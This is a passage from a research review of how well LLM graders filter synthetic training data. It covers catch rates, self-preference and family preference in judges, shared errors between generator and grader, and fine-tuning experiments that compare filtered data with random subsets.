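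Agreement with people is better evidence, but a filter can agree with them often and still be useless. If 95 of 100 examples are good, a grader that accepts everything agrees with accurate human labels 95% of the time but catches none of the bad examples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore measures separately how often a grader accepts correct answers and how often it rejects incorrect ones.

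The same paper shows when the share of accepted examples overstates the share of good ones and when it understates it. The grader from the earlier worked example catches 70% of bad examples and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If half of a batch is good, this grader accepts 60% of it, which is an overstatement. If 95% is good, it accepts only 87%. The two shares match only when 75% of the batch is good.

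### Tests on wrong answers

Random samples chosen for audits contain few bad examples when the generator is good. Researchers can measure the catch rate more directly by giving graders many answers that people have already judged wrong.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) asked language models to judge whether model-written feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students was valid. Even the best models available recognised less than 25% of the invalid feedback, though they recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback.

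If 20% of a batch were bad, a filter with those rates would only reduce that share to about 16%. The group also tried letting a minority of graders veto an example, which worked better than majority voting but could not help much when hardly any graders objected.

*UDHRBench* (2026) found the same tendency in three of four models that judged whether responses violated human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. For Fanar, misses outnumbered wrong flags by about 14 to 1 with one prompt and 20 to 1 with another, and by about 5 to 1 when the prompt included worked examples. ChatGPT was the exception. (These ratios also depend on how many of the responses were violations, so they are not catch rates.)

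Fanar's own safety filter also refused to judge many of the responses that violated human rights. A developer who uses such a model as a grader must decide what to do with examples that get no score. If the program keeps them by default, some of the worst will pass.

Graders are often lenient, but not always. GPT-5 Nano rejected many good questions in *RARE*, and GPT-4o did the same in *ChronoPlay* under the "zero tolerance" prompt. Both had instructions to fail an item for any single fault. A grader's leniency seems to depend on the prompt and the task as well as the model, so one filter's catch rate may not apply to another.

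### How much a reference answer helps

Graders do much better when the prompt includes a correct answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), GPT-4o answered legal questions, and a grader compared its responses with the official answers. Two authors also rated the responses. The table gives percentages of all responses.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepted | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
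| Grader rejected | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

Incorrect answers made up 28.0% of the total. The grader rejected 97% of them (27.1 percentage points), and only 1.4% of the answers it kept were incorrect. It also rejected 15% of the correct answers, some of which agreed with the official answer but were less specific.

Bhushan and colleagues ran a similar check. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the reference answers and had it mark 111 responses that experts had also labelled. It rejected 57 of the 61 wrong responses (93%), but also 9 of the 50 correct ones. Of the 45 it accepted, 4 (about 9%) were wrong. The error rate among accepted responses is this high, despite the good catch rate, because more than half of all the responses were wrong to begin with.

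All four missed errors were in responses that the model wrote from memory. These responses were longer than those based on retrieved passages, and the experts agreed about them less often. Short factual answers are easier to grade. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a grader given the correct answer agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of questions with one answer and 99.3% of questions with several.

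According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while graders that rely only on references mark down correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several graders does not help with these missed correct answers, since they all use the same incomplete reference.

Developers who filter synthetic data rarely have an answer key, though, and a source document or a second model's answer can only partly replace one.

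### Questions the grader cannot solve

Without a reference answer, a grader can still check some answers more easily than it could produce them. For example, it can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting the number back in. But if it does not know the date of an obscure treaty, it can judge only whether a proposed date sounds right.

Son and colleagues' graders encountered this limit on research-level mathematics, but it should be less severe for everyday instructions, most of which a strong model can handle.

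The X-Coder pipeline discarded tasks for which GPT-5 could not pass a single test. Wu and colleagues reasoned that such tasks were probably ambiguous or missing information. That is plausible, but the rule also removes sound tasks that are too hard for GPT-5, and tasks where GPT-5 was right and the voted test outputs were wrong. The discarded 36.9% may contain all three kinds. Losing the sound but difficult tasks does the most harm if a developer wants to train a model to surpass its checker.

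Human experts run into the same limit. Four astronomy researchers answered a tenth of the questions in the *DomainCQA* benchmark and scored 39% on the advanced ones, while GPT-4o scored 73% on the full advanced set. Lu and colleagues suggest that the researchers struggled outside their own subfields. But Claude wrote the original reference answers and another model marked the responses, so the researchers may also have lost points for good answers that differed from the reference. The sample was only about 18 questions. Still, a general background in a field may not be enough to audit specialist data.

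### Newer graders

Most of the graders in these human checks are from 2024 or 2025, and several are small models, so the results probably understate how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The comparison with GPT-6 Sol involves a much newer model, but it has no human labels from which to calculate a catch rate.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares eight graders of different strengths on picking the better of two responses. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. MiniMax models, which were more accurate, still changed 12% to 15%. Adding harmless padding to a response also swayed the stronger graders much less.

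Better graders may lower the residual error rate by less than these results suggest. Generators also improve, and a strong generator's errors may be harder to spot, as seems to have happened with the public health questions. A developer who upgrades both models needs to measure the catch rate again.

### Which errors get through

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of different kinds of error. Its main test set has 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 errors of three kinds. Surface errors include impossible dates such as 30 February. Domain errors include wrong financial terms, such as "price-to-book ratio" in place of "price-to-earnings ratio". Reasoning errors include contradictions between distant parts of a document, such as growth of 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in a table.

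The table shows the percentage of each kind that two models and a group of people found.

| Kind of error | GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 79 | 50 | 61 |
| Domain | 52 | 33 | 45 |
| Reasoning | 57 | 23 | 44 |

An error counted as found only if the model or person identified both the right sentence and the right type of error, so scores might be higher if they only had to say whether something was wrong. GPT-4o found more errors than people did, but only 28% to 43% of the errors it reported were real, compared with 83% to 85% for people. GPT-4o had also generated the planted errors, which may have helped it find them.

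These models are old, and current ones would probably find more errors. But people also found surface errors more easily than the other two kinds, which suggests that the difference comes partly from the errors themselves.

Audits of accepted data show the same pattern. In most of the invalid public health questions that Harris and colleagues found, one of the supposedly wrong options was as good as the official answer. A grader will miss this fault if it only confirms the official answer and doesn't assess the other options. In *PersonaKnob*, the most common fault was a poor contrast between two responses, which a reader can notice only by comparing them.

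The errors most likely to get through, then, are in text that reads well on its own and whose faults appear only when the grader compares it with something else, such as a fact it may not know, a figure several pages away or another answer that is equally good. Catching a self-contradiction takes no outside knowledge, but it is still hard in a long response, where the grader has to connect two statements that are far apart. In experiments by He, Gu and colleagues, a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from about 2,500 words to 50,000.

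## Do graders favour their own text?

Some pipelines use one model both to write examples and to score them. *Mimir* and *ChronoPlay* did this, and the grader for Apertus had written more than a fifth of the responses it ranked highest. Such a grader may score its own work too generously, which is called self-preference. People often confuse self-preference with three other tendencies that affect a filter differently.

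| Tendency | Invented example | Effect on a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The grader gives its own answer a 5 and an equally good answer from an unrelated model a 4. | The grader's own text passes too easily. |
| Family preference | The grader gives the extra point to a smaller model from the same developer. | Text by related models passes too easily. |
| Taste for model-written text | The grader gives the extra point to any model's answer over a person's. | Human-written examples drop out of mixed datasets. |
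| Shared false beliefs | The generator writes that water boils at 90 °C at sea level, and the grader would give the same figure. | False statements get full marks. |

(A model's "belief" here means only the answer it tends to give.)

Only shared false beliefs make a false statement look true to the grader, and no threshold will remove a false statement that gets full marks. The other tendencies add points to a text whatever it claims. If one generator wrote the whole batch, those extra points amount to leniency, and a developer can offset them with a higher threshold as long as the scores are not already at the maximum. If several generators wrote it, the extra points change whose text passes the filter.

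### Favouritism or good judgment?

A grader that gives its own answers the highest scores may have written the best answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), GPT-5's solutions to programming problems passed 94% of the tests, while those of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, passed 48%. An accurate grader would prefer GPT-5's solutions, even if the grader was GPT-5. To detect self-preference, researchers need an independent measure of how good each answer is.

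Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained raters scored each answer on six criteria, including completeness, helpfulness and factual correctness, and the nine models scored the same answers by the same rules. These were pointwise scores, the kind that most filters use. The group then fitted this equation:

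grader's score = a + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the grader's own) + λ (if another model in its family wrote it) + random error

Here, a covers the grader's general leniency and differences between criteria, β measures how closely the grader follows the human scores, γ is self-preference, and λ is family preference. For example, if a is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, the grader gives an answer that people score at 0.5 a score of 0.40 when an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 when the grader wrote it.

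The estimates of γ were positive for the two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and close to zero for two older Claude models. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness to the source. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, but enough to change the order of closely matched models because most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. In a filter that scores answers out of five, an average effect of 0.02 could mean one extra point on roughly one answer in ten, which would matter only for answers near the threshold.

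For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-preference was larger on factual correctness than on other criteria. Favouritism could explain this, but so could repeated errors, because a model that gets a fact wrong when writing will probably get it wrong again when grading and so overrate that answer. Both would raise γ, so the equation cannot separate them.

The human scores are an imperfect standard too. All three raters agreed in 81% of cases, but most scores were high, so they would often have agreed by chance. The results still held when the group controlled for answer length, and when it replaced the human scores with scores from models in other families.

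### Other models as the standard

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, relied on other models from the start. They asked each grader to choose between its own answer and another model's, and had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 judge the same pairs. They called the combined verdict of these three the gold judgment, and measured bias as a difference:

bias = share of comparisons the grader awards to itself − share the gold judgment awards to it

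Whether a grader appears to favour its own text depends on the standard used for comparison. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time and the gold judgment favoured them 54.5% of the time. Qwen appeared to favour its own answers when compared with Llama, but if anything it slightly underrated them relative to the gold judgment.

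Chen and colleagues checked the gold judgment by having people judge 100 pairs. The people and the gold judgment gave one model similar overall win rates (63% and 66%) but agreed on only 74 of the pairs. The gold judgment is therefore more useful for measuring average bias than for deciding which answer in a pair is better.

Small models seemed far more biased than large ones, but a weak grader can get a high bias figure without favouring itself. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, the bias was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. If a grader's answers deserve to win 8% of the time, but it chooses at random because it cannot tell good answers from bad ones, it awards itself 50% of the comparisons and its measured bias is 42 points.

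Some of the bias seems to come from style. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same lively style, one small Llama model's bias towards its own answers fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Chen and colleagues report that the rewriting barely changed the content.

### Votes for wrong answers

Tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems, don't need a panel. Earlier studies counted how often a grader voted for its own wrong answer over another model's right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method is flawed because a grader that got a question wrong may be unable to judge any answer to it, and might vote for a wrong answer whichever model wrote it.

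They therefore added a control. On each question, they replaced the grader's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model, kept the competing answer the same, and asked the grader to choose again:

self-preference = probability of a vote for its own wrong answer − probability of a vote for another model's wrong answer

The group repeated four earlier experiments this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. About 90% of the self-preference in the original measurements disappeared, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows the remaining self-preference for five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. The figures are average probabilities, and the "other model" column can be calculated from the other two.

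| Grader | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for other model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |

Here self-preference grows with size, while Chen and colleagues found that it shrinks. The two results can both be right, because Chen and colleagues averaged over all comparisons and this table covers only those the grader deserved to lose. Roytburg and colleagues break the overall figure into two parts:

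overall bias = (share it deserves to lose × how often it votes for itself there) − (share it deserves to win × how often it votes against itself there)

Suppose a strong model should win 90% of its comparisons. It picks its own answer in 60% of the comparisons it should lose, and the other answer in 5% of those it should win. Its overall bias is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.05, or 1.5 points. A weak model that should win 40% of its comparisons and picks at random has an overall bias of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 points. The strong model looks less biased overall because it should lose fewer comparisons, even though it picks its own answer more often in those it should lose.

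The votes that the control subtracts still matter to a developer, because a filter can pass a false example whether the grader is biased or incompetent. Qwen2.5-72B gave about 43% of its vote to other models' wrong answers, even with the right answer beside them. The control shows that changing the generator would have prevented only some of these errors.

### Yes/no verdicts on single answers

Graders used for filtering rarely choose between two answers, so the experiment by Pombal and colleagues is closer to how they are used. Twelve models wrote solutions to 177 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Each model then judged every solution, including its own, against 5,685 tests, giving a yes/no verdict on whether the solution passed each one. The correct verdicts came from the benchmark's own test results.

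For each grader, the group looked only at failed tests and calculated:

ratio = share of its own failures that the grader passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A generally lenient grader has a ratio near 1, because it is lenient to everyone.

| Grader | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
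| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 caught 98% of unrelated models' failures but only 62% of its own. It failed about 6% of the tests, so if it filtered its own results and never rejected a good one, the residual error rate would be about 2.3%. With a 98% catch rate, it would be about 0.1%.

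Pombal and colleagues confirm that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, so a grader could pass them without favouring its own text. To allow for this, they compared GPT-5 with three other capable models, one at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's. Each comparison covered fewer than 250 tests, but every uncertainty range lay entirely above 3. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, though, so one failure may still have been easier to spot.

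Neither length nor familiarity accounted for the effect. On the programming problems, the average ratio rose from 0.90 for a grader's shortest solutions to 5.32 for its longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. Some researchers had suggested that graders favour any text that is predictable to them, which usually includes their own. The group therefore also compared texts of similar perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a given model. Among the most predictable solutions, the ratio was still 1.48. Few of the graders' own solutions were unpredictable, so the comparison gives little evidence about those.

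Self-recognition was more clearly linked to leniency. The group asked nine of the models whether they had written each text. The ratio was 1.88 when a grader identified its own solution and 0.72 when it did not. This does not prove that recognition causes the leniency, because a solution that is typical of a model may be easy for it to recognise and also contain the mistakes it tends to miss.

The problem was much smaller on other tasks. With simple instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.3, and few differed clearly from 1. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, but five of the twelve graders marked their own answers more harshly than others'. The correct verdicts for HealthBench are less certain because they came from a majority vote of five models.

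The group tried different ways of grading the simple instructions and found considerably stronger self-preference when the grader chose between two answers than when it gave a yes/no verdict or a numerical score. The figures from Chen and colleagues and from Roytburg and colleagues all come from choices between two answers, so they may overstate the effect on an ordinary filter.

### A shared taste for model-written text

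Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed a different kind of experiment in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found almost no self-preference. Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, described products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between each description and one written by a person.

The models clearly liked model-written text. Each of the five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's only 36% of the time. To see whether a model liked its own text even more, Żatuchin fitted this equation:

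share of choices for the model's text = average + effect of the writer + effect of the chooser + γ (if they are the same model)

The writer's effect allows for text that every model likes, and the chooser's effect for a model that likes all model-written text. For products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and those of the other models 77.5% of the time, so γ was 1.3 percentage points. Over all three kinds of item it was 1.9 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The data could reliably have revealed an effect of about 3.4 points or more. (Żatuchin discloses running a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, for which a shared taste would matter.)

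This is consistent with most of what Pombal and colleagues found. A model can miss errors in its own code without favouring its own advertising copy. The experiment could not reveal missed errors, because the descriptions were not right or wrong in the way that a program is.

The two papers differ more directly on how widespread self-preference is, but averaging explains much of the difference. Pombal and colleagues published every grader's average score for every model on HealthBench. With Żatuchin's method, those scores give an average self-preference of about 1.5 points out of 100, which is also small. Nearly all of it comes from two graders: Gemma 3 4B, which overrated itself by almost 11 points, and GPT-5, which did so by between 4 and 5. The others were close to zero or slightly negative. If one of Żatuchin's five models had favoured itself by 10 points and the rest not at all, the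 average would have been 2 points, about what Żatuchin found. A low average therefore doesn't show that a particular grader is free of self-preference.

Researchers still disagree about whether authorship itself matters once a comparison fully accounts for how hard the text is to judge. GPT-5's programming results suggest that it can, but they come from one model on one kind of task.

A grader that prefers model-written text is not always wrong. *Location-Aware Visual Question Generation with Lightweight Models* (Suwono, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of questions that GPT-4 wrote and that might keep a driver talking. Crowd workers rated these questions slightly above ones that people wrote, at 4.04 compared with 3.95 out of 5, so a grader with the same preference would have agreed with them. In a fully synthetic dataset, a general preference for model-written text can't exclude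 human text, because there is none. It can still raise every score, which is one more reason not to read much into a high average.

### Related models

A grader that is a different model from the generator may still favour the generator's text if both belong to the same family. In the human-scored experiment by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, GPT and Claude graders also overrated other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. Żatuchin cites two 2026 studies that found family effects of roughly 3 to 12 points, but Żatuchin's own reanalysis found none between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only related pair in the data.

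Family preference is as hard to separate from difficulty as self-preference is. GPT-5 passed about 7% of the failures of GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. That looks like strong family preference. But GPT-5 also passed about 6% of the failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to a different family and is also a strong programmer. (These percentages follow from the paper's one-to-one comparisons. The paper also gives GPT-5 a family ratio of 11.9, but this matches its other figures only if it includes GPT-5's own solutions.)

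Unequal rejection rates can easily mislead, as the filter used for *pdfQA* shows. Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write questions and answers about long documents, then filtered them with a related model, GPT-4.1-mini. The filter removed 20.4% of these synthetic pairs and 58% of pairs from nine human-made datasets.

This could be bias towards a related model's text, but the main reason was that the filter required questions that made sense for a whole document. Many of the human questions had been written about a single table and referred to "the table". People then checked samples of 200 synthetic and 100 human pairs that had passed the filter, and found 88% and 91% entirely correct. That difference could easily be chance.

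The 12% error rate among the synthetic pairs is partly due to a later step, in which the group kept only pairs that GPT-4o-mini had failed to answer correctly. A model is usually marked wrong when the official answer is itself wrong, so this step raises the error rate. If every pair removed in this step was sound, only about 4% of the pairs that passed the quality filter were faulty.

Models from different companies can also be related through their training data. Alpaca, for example, learned from text that an OpenAI model had written. When a grader overrates a model because the two are related, researchers call the bias preference leakage. The two may be the same model or belong to the same family, or one may have learned from the other's output. According to Pombal and colleagues' summary of the 2025 paper that introduced the term, graders can favour models trained on data that the graders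 wrote.

Any preference graders have for their own text matters to a developer who fine-tunes a model on text from one company's model and then uses a model from the same company to judge the result. The fine-tuned model may score higher because it writes like its teacher. This can happen even if the filter worked perfectly, because the model learns style as well as facts from the training data.

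A test of self-preference may miss such a link. Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. One possible reason is that their answers became more alike, so each model rated the other's answers about as highly as its own. The test would then show little bias, although either model might still overrate the other's text.

### False beliefs in common

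Graders and generators share mistakes as well as preferences. The clearest sign in the work of Pombal and colleagues comes from tests that all twelve models had failed. The only correct verdict on these was "fail", so if graders tended to pass the same solutions, they were making the same errors. Five graders from five different model families agreed with one another more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.15 on the programming problems and 0.31 on the simple instructions, although the second figure rests on only 60 items.

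An older experiment, which Żatuchin also reanalysed, comes closer to the problem of false facts. Four models each answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection of documents and one written by a model. The average lean towards the model-written passage was 0.595 when the answering model had written it, 0.555 when a sibling had, and 0.393 when an unrelated model had. Żatuchin points out that a passage a model writes from memory repeats what that model would have answered without it. The models may therefore have preferred passages that agreed with their own answers, as a sibling's passages also tend to do.

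Without a source document, a grader can miss errors it shares with the generator. In a hypothetical batch of 100 false statements, 40 are slips the generator would not usually make and 60 are errors it makes consistently. Assume that an unrelated grader shares half of the consistent errors, and that each grader catches 80% of the errors it does not share and none of those it does. The generator would then catch 32 of the false statements when grading its own text, while the unrelated grader would catch 56.

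| Kind of false statement | Number | Caught by the same model | Caught by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Consistent error that both models share | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistent error by the generator alone | 30 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | 56 |

The unrelated grader raises the share of false statements caught from 32% to 56%, with no change in favouritism. Nearly half still pass, and most of these are errors the two models share. A developer's gain in practice therefore depends on how much the models' errors overlap. The earlier comparison of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 showed that this overlap is considerable for strong models.

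### Does a grader from another developer solve the problem?

A grader from another developer cannot favour its own text, because it wrote none of the batch, and it is less likely to favour text from a related model. It should also catch some false statements that the generator would miss when checking its own output. *HoneyBee*, which paired ChatGPT with Claude, had these advantages. But an unrelated grader may still favour model-written text in general and miss some of the same false statements as the generator.

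A grader's accuracy can matter more than whether it is grading its own text. On the programming problems, GPT-5 did poorly, passing 38% of its own failed solutions, but Gemma 3 27B passed 51% of the failed solutions from unrelated models, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 58%. A developer who replaced GPT-5 with either of them to avoid self-preference would probably have let more errors through. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 17%, looks like a better replacement, but that figure is an average over mostly weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to catch than GPT-5's.

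Qwen3-235B passed only 8% of unrelated models' failures, but it did so by rejecting many results. Its overall accuracy was 65%, which implies that it wrongly failed about 45% of the correct ones. A developer who compared graders only by the errors they let through would choose it and lose nearly half of the good data.

Correcting a biased grader does not look like an easy alternative. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to reduce self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B when it chose between news summaries. A prompt that warned the model about the bias corrected none of its biased choices and changed most of its correct ones. Adjusting the model's internal activations corrected up to 97% of the biased choices, but also reversed about half or more of the choices in which the model had rightly preferred its own summary. This was one small model, but the result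 suggests that it is hard to remove favouritism without also losing correct judgments.

The case for an unrelated grader is strongest when it is at least as accurate as the generator and did not learn from the generator's output. The developer also needs to test it on the generator's mistakes, because a grader that catches other models' errors may miss these. GPT-5 caught 98% of unrelated models' failures, but that figure did not indicate how well it would catch its own.

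## Training experiments: does filtering produce better models?

A filter that lets some errors through is still worth using if it leads to better models. To test this, researchers fine-tune copies of one model on different datasets and give the copies the same tests. They compare the copy trained on filtered data with one trained on the full set to see whether discarding examples helps. A further comparison, with a copy trained on a random subset of the same size, shows whether the grader's scores contributed to any gain.

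### AlpaGasus: a fifth of the data

The best-known early experiment made both comparisons. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score all 52,002 Alpaca examples for accuracy, from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. They kept the 9,229 examples (18%) that scored at least 4.5 and fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on them with Alpaca's original training settings.

GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 730 test instructions from four collections. It judged each pair in both orders, since graders can favour an answer because of its position. At both model sizes, the models trained on filtered data beat those trained on the full set in all four collections. They also beat models trained on 9,229 random examples.

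ChatGPT and GPT-4 both come from OpenAI, so a shared bias could explain some of this advantage. The group therefore had three people compare the two larger models' answers to 160 of the instructions. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

The group also ran four benchmarks with fixed answers. The averages in the last row follow from the published scores.

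| Benchmark | 7B, random 9k | 7B, filtered 9k | 7B, full 52k | 13B, random 9k | 13B, filtered 9k | 13B, full 52k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 | 38.60 | 38.92 | 38.67 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 | 33.40 | 34.40 | 33.84 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 | 15.24 | 15.86 | 15.74 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 | 44.98 | 46.12 | 47.89 |
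| Average | 26.6 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 34.0 |

Models trained on the filtered data outscored those trained on the random subset in every comparison, but sometimes by very little. HumanEval has 164 problems, so its differences of about 0.6 points amount to one extra problem solved. Compared with training on the full set, training on the filtered data gave higher scores on three benchmarks but a score about two points lower on MMLU, which made its average slightly lower. On these tests, a fifth of the data was about as good as all of it, which is still useful because it cut the smaller model's training time from 80 minutes to 14.

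Chen and colleagues also tried a threshold of 4.0, which kept about 39,000 examples. Lowering the threshold by half a point added roughly 30,000 examples, more than half the dataset, all of which must have scored exactly 4. The model trained on the 39,000 examples beat the full-set model in two of the four collections and showed no advantage in the other two. It did worse than the model trained on 9,229.

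This is evidence for a strict threshold, but the extra half point may not have measured accuracy. In one published example, a response comparing commercial and investment banks scored 4.0. ChatGPT's explanation listed no mistakes, only a need for more detail and more specific examples. If many of the 4s were like this, the stricter threshold mostly selected fuller answers. The instructions given to GPT-4 for judging the finished models listed level of detail as a criterion, so a model trained on fuller answers could have won votes even if those answers were no more accurate.

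### Random choice as a rival

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six selection methods on two much larger pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has more than a million examples from 16 sources, and the second pool was about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Each method picked 10,000 examples, and the group compared the results with five random draws of the same size.

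The methods were "self-scoring", meaning that they used no stronger outside model. One favoured responses that were hard for the model being trained to predict, and another favoured text that compresses poorly. SelectIT, the method most like a grader, had the base model, or a small and a large version of it, rate each example from 1 to 5, and gave more weight to confident and consistent ratings.

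The table shows average scores over five benchmarks.

| Training data | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat | Llama3-8B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws (range) | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Best of the six methods | 59.6 | 53.5 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Examples chosen for length | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
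| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

SelectIT scored below the random average in all four columns. Even the best method in each column, picked with hindsight, was never more than about a point above the best random draw. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the test was probably weak. It seems to have pooled very different tasks, with scores from about 30% to over 80%, and a gain of a point or two would be hard to detect against that much variation.

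Xia and colleagues left out methods that use an external grader because scoring pools of this size would cost too much. Their result therefore does not contradict *AlpaGasus*, and selecting by ChatGPT's scores might have beaten random selection here too. Most of the six methods were also not designed to detect wrong answers. A response that a model predicts poorly may be informative, but it may also be false. Selecting the top 1% of a large pool also differs from discarding its worst examples.

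Two random sets of 10,000 examples from the same pool produced models 2.2 points apart on average, with larger gaps on individual benchmarks. In *AlpaGasus*, training on the filtered data beat training on a random subset by at most 1.9 points on any benchmark. A gain of that size over a single random subset could be luck, although the spread between the two random sets is only a rough guide because the models and datasets were different.

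### A filter that lowered accuracy

The grading step in *ALoFTRAG* (Devine, 2025) seems to have done harm. The method adapts a model to answer questions from a particular collection of documents. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, wrote a question and an answer for each passage, then rated both from 0 to 10. Devine removed any pair in which either rating fell below 8. The same model was then trained on the remaining pairs to pick the right passage out of ten and answer from it.

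Devine repeated this on 20 datasets in 26 languages, with and without the rating step.

| | Before training | Trained with the filter | Trained without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 75.0% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| Correct passage cited | 69.4% | 77.7% | 82.9% |

Models trained on unfiltered data cited the correct passage more often than models trained on filtered data on all 20 datasets, and answered more accurately on 14. A program checked the citations against the known source, so a grader's preferences cannot explain the citation result. GPT-4o judged the accuracy of the answers.

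The five-point loss is puzzling because the filter removed an average of only 2.4% of questions and 1.4% of answers. The removed pairs may have been unusually valuable, perhaps because they were difficult, or something else may have differed between the training runs. The filter probably did not help because the generator graded its own output and gave nearly everything at least 8 out of 10, which left little chance to remove errors.

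Another filter in the same pipeline did slightly better. Before writing any questions, the model rated how much useful information each passage contained, and Devine dropped passages that scored below 8. Skipping that step lowered answer accuracy from 78.0% to 77.0% but raised citation accuracy from 77.7% to 79.0%.

### Web agents and the cutoff test

The most direct evidence about thresholds comes from *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to use websites. Each agent looks at a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click or a scroll, and repeats until it finishes the task. The training data consists of recorded attempts rather than questions and answers, but the filter works the same way, treating each action as an example.

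The pipeline had four stages:

1. OpenAI's computer-use model attempted 1,326 tasks 16 times each, which produced about 21,000 recordings.
2. GPT-4o judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and the group kept 13,338.
3. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored every action in those attempts from 0 to 10.
4. The group fine-tuned Qwen models to reproduce only the actions that scored above 5. Lower-scoring actions stayed in the recordings as context, so the model could see a mistake and learn the recovery from it.

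More than half of the actions scored below 5, even though every recording had passed as a success. An agent can click the wrong link, go back and still complete the task.

The group checked the grader by scoring 100 random actions by hand.

| | o4-mini: 5 or more | o4-mini: below 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: 5 or more | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| People: below 5 | 11 | 37 | 48 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

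By human judgment, 11 of the 47 actions that passed were bad, a residual error rate of 23%. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The grader caught 77% of the bad actions and rejected 31% of the good ones. According to He and colleagues, it was often harsher than people on exploratory actions that were not actually wrong. (The check counted a 5 as a pass, whereas the filter discarded 5s, so the real training data may have been somewhat cleaner.)

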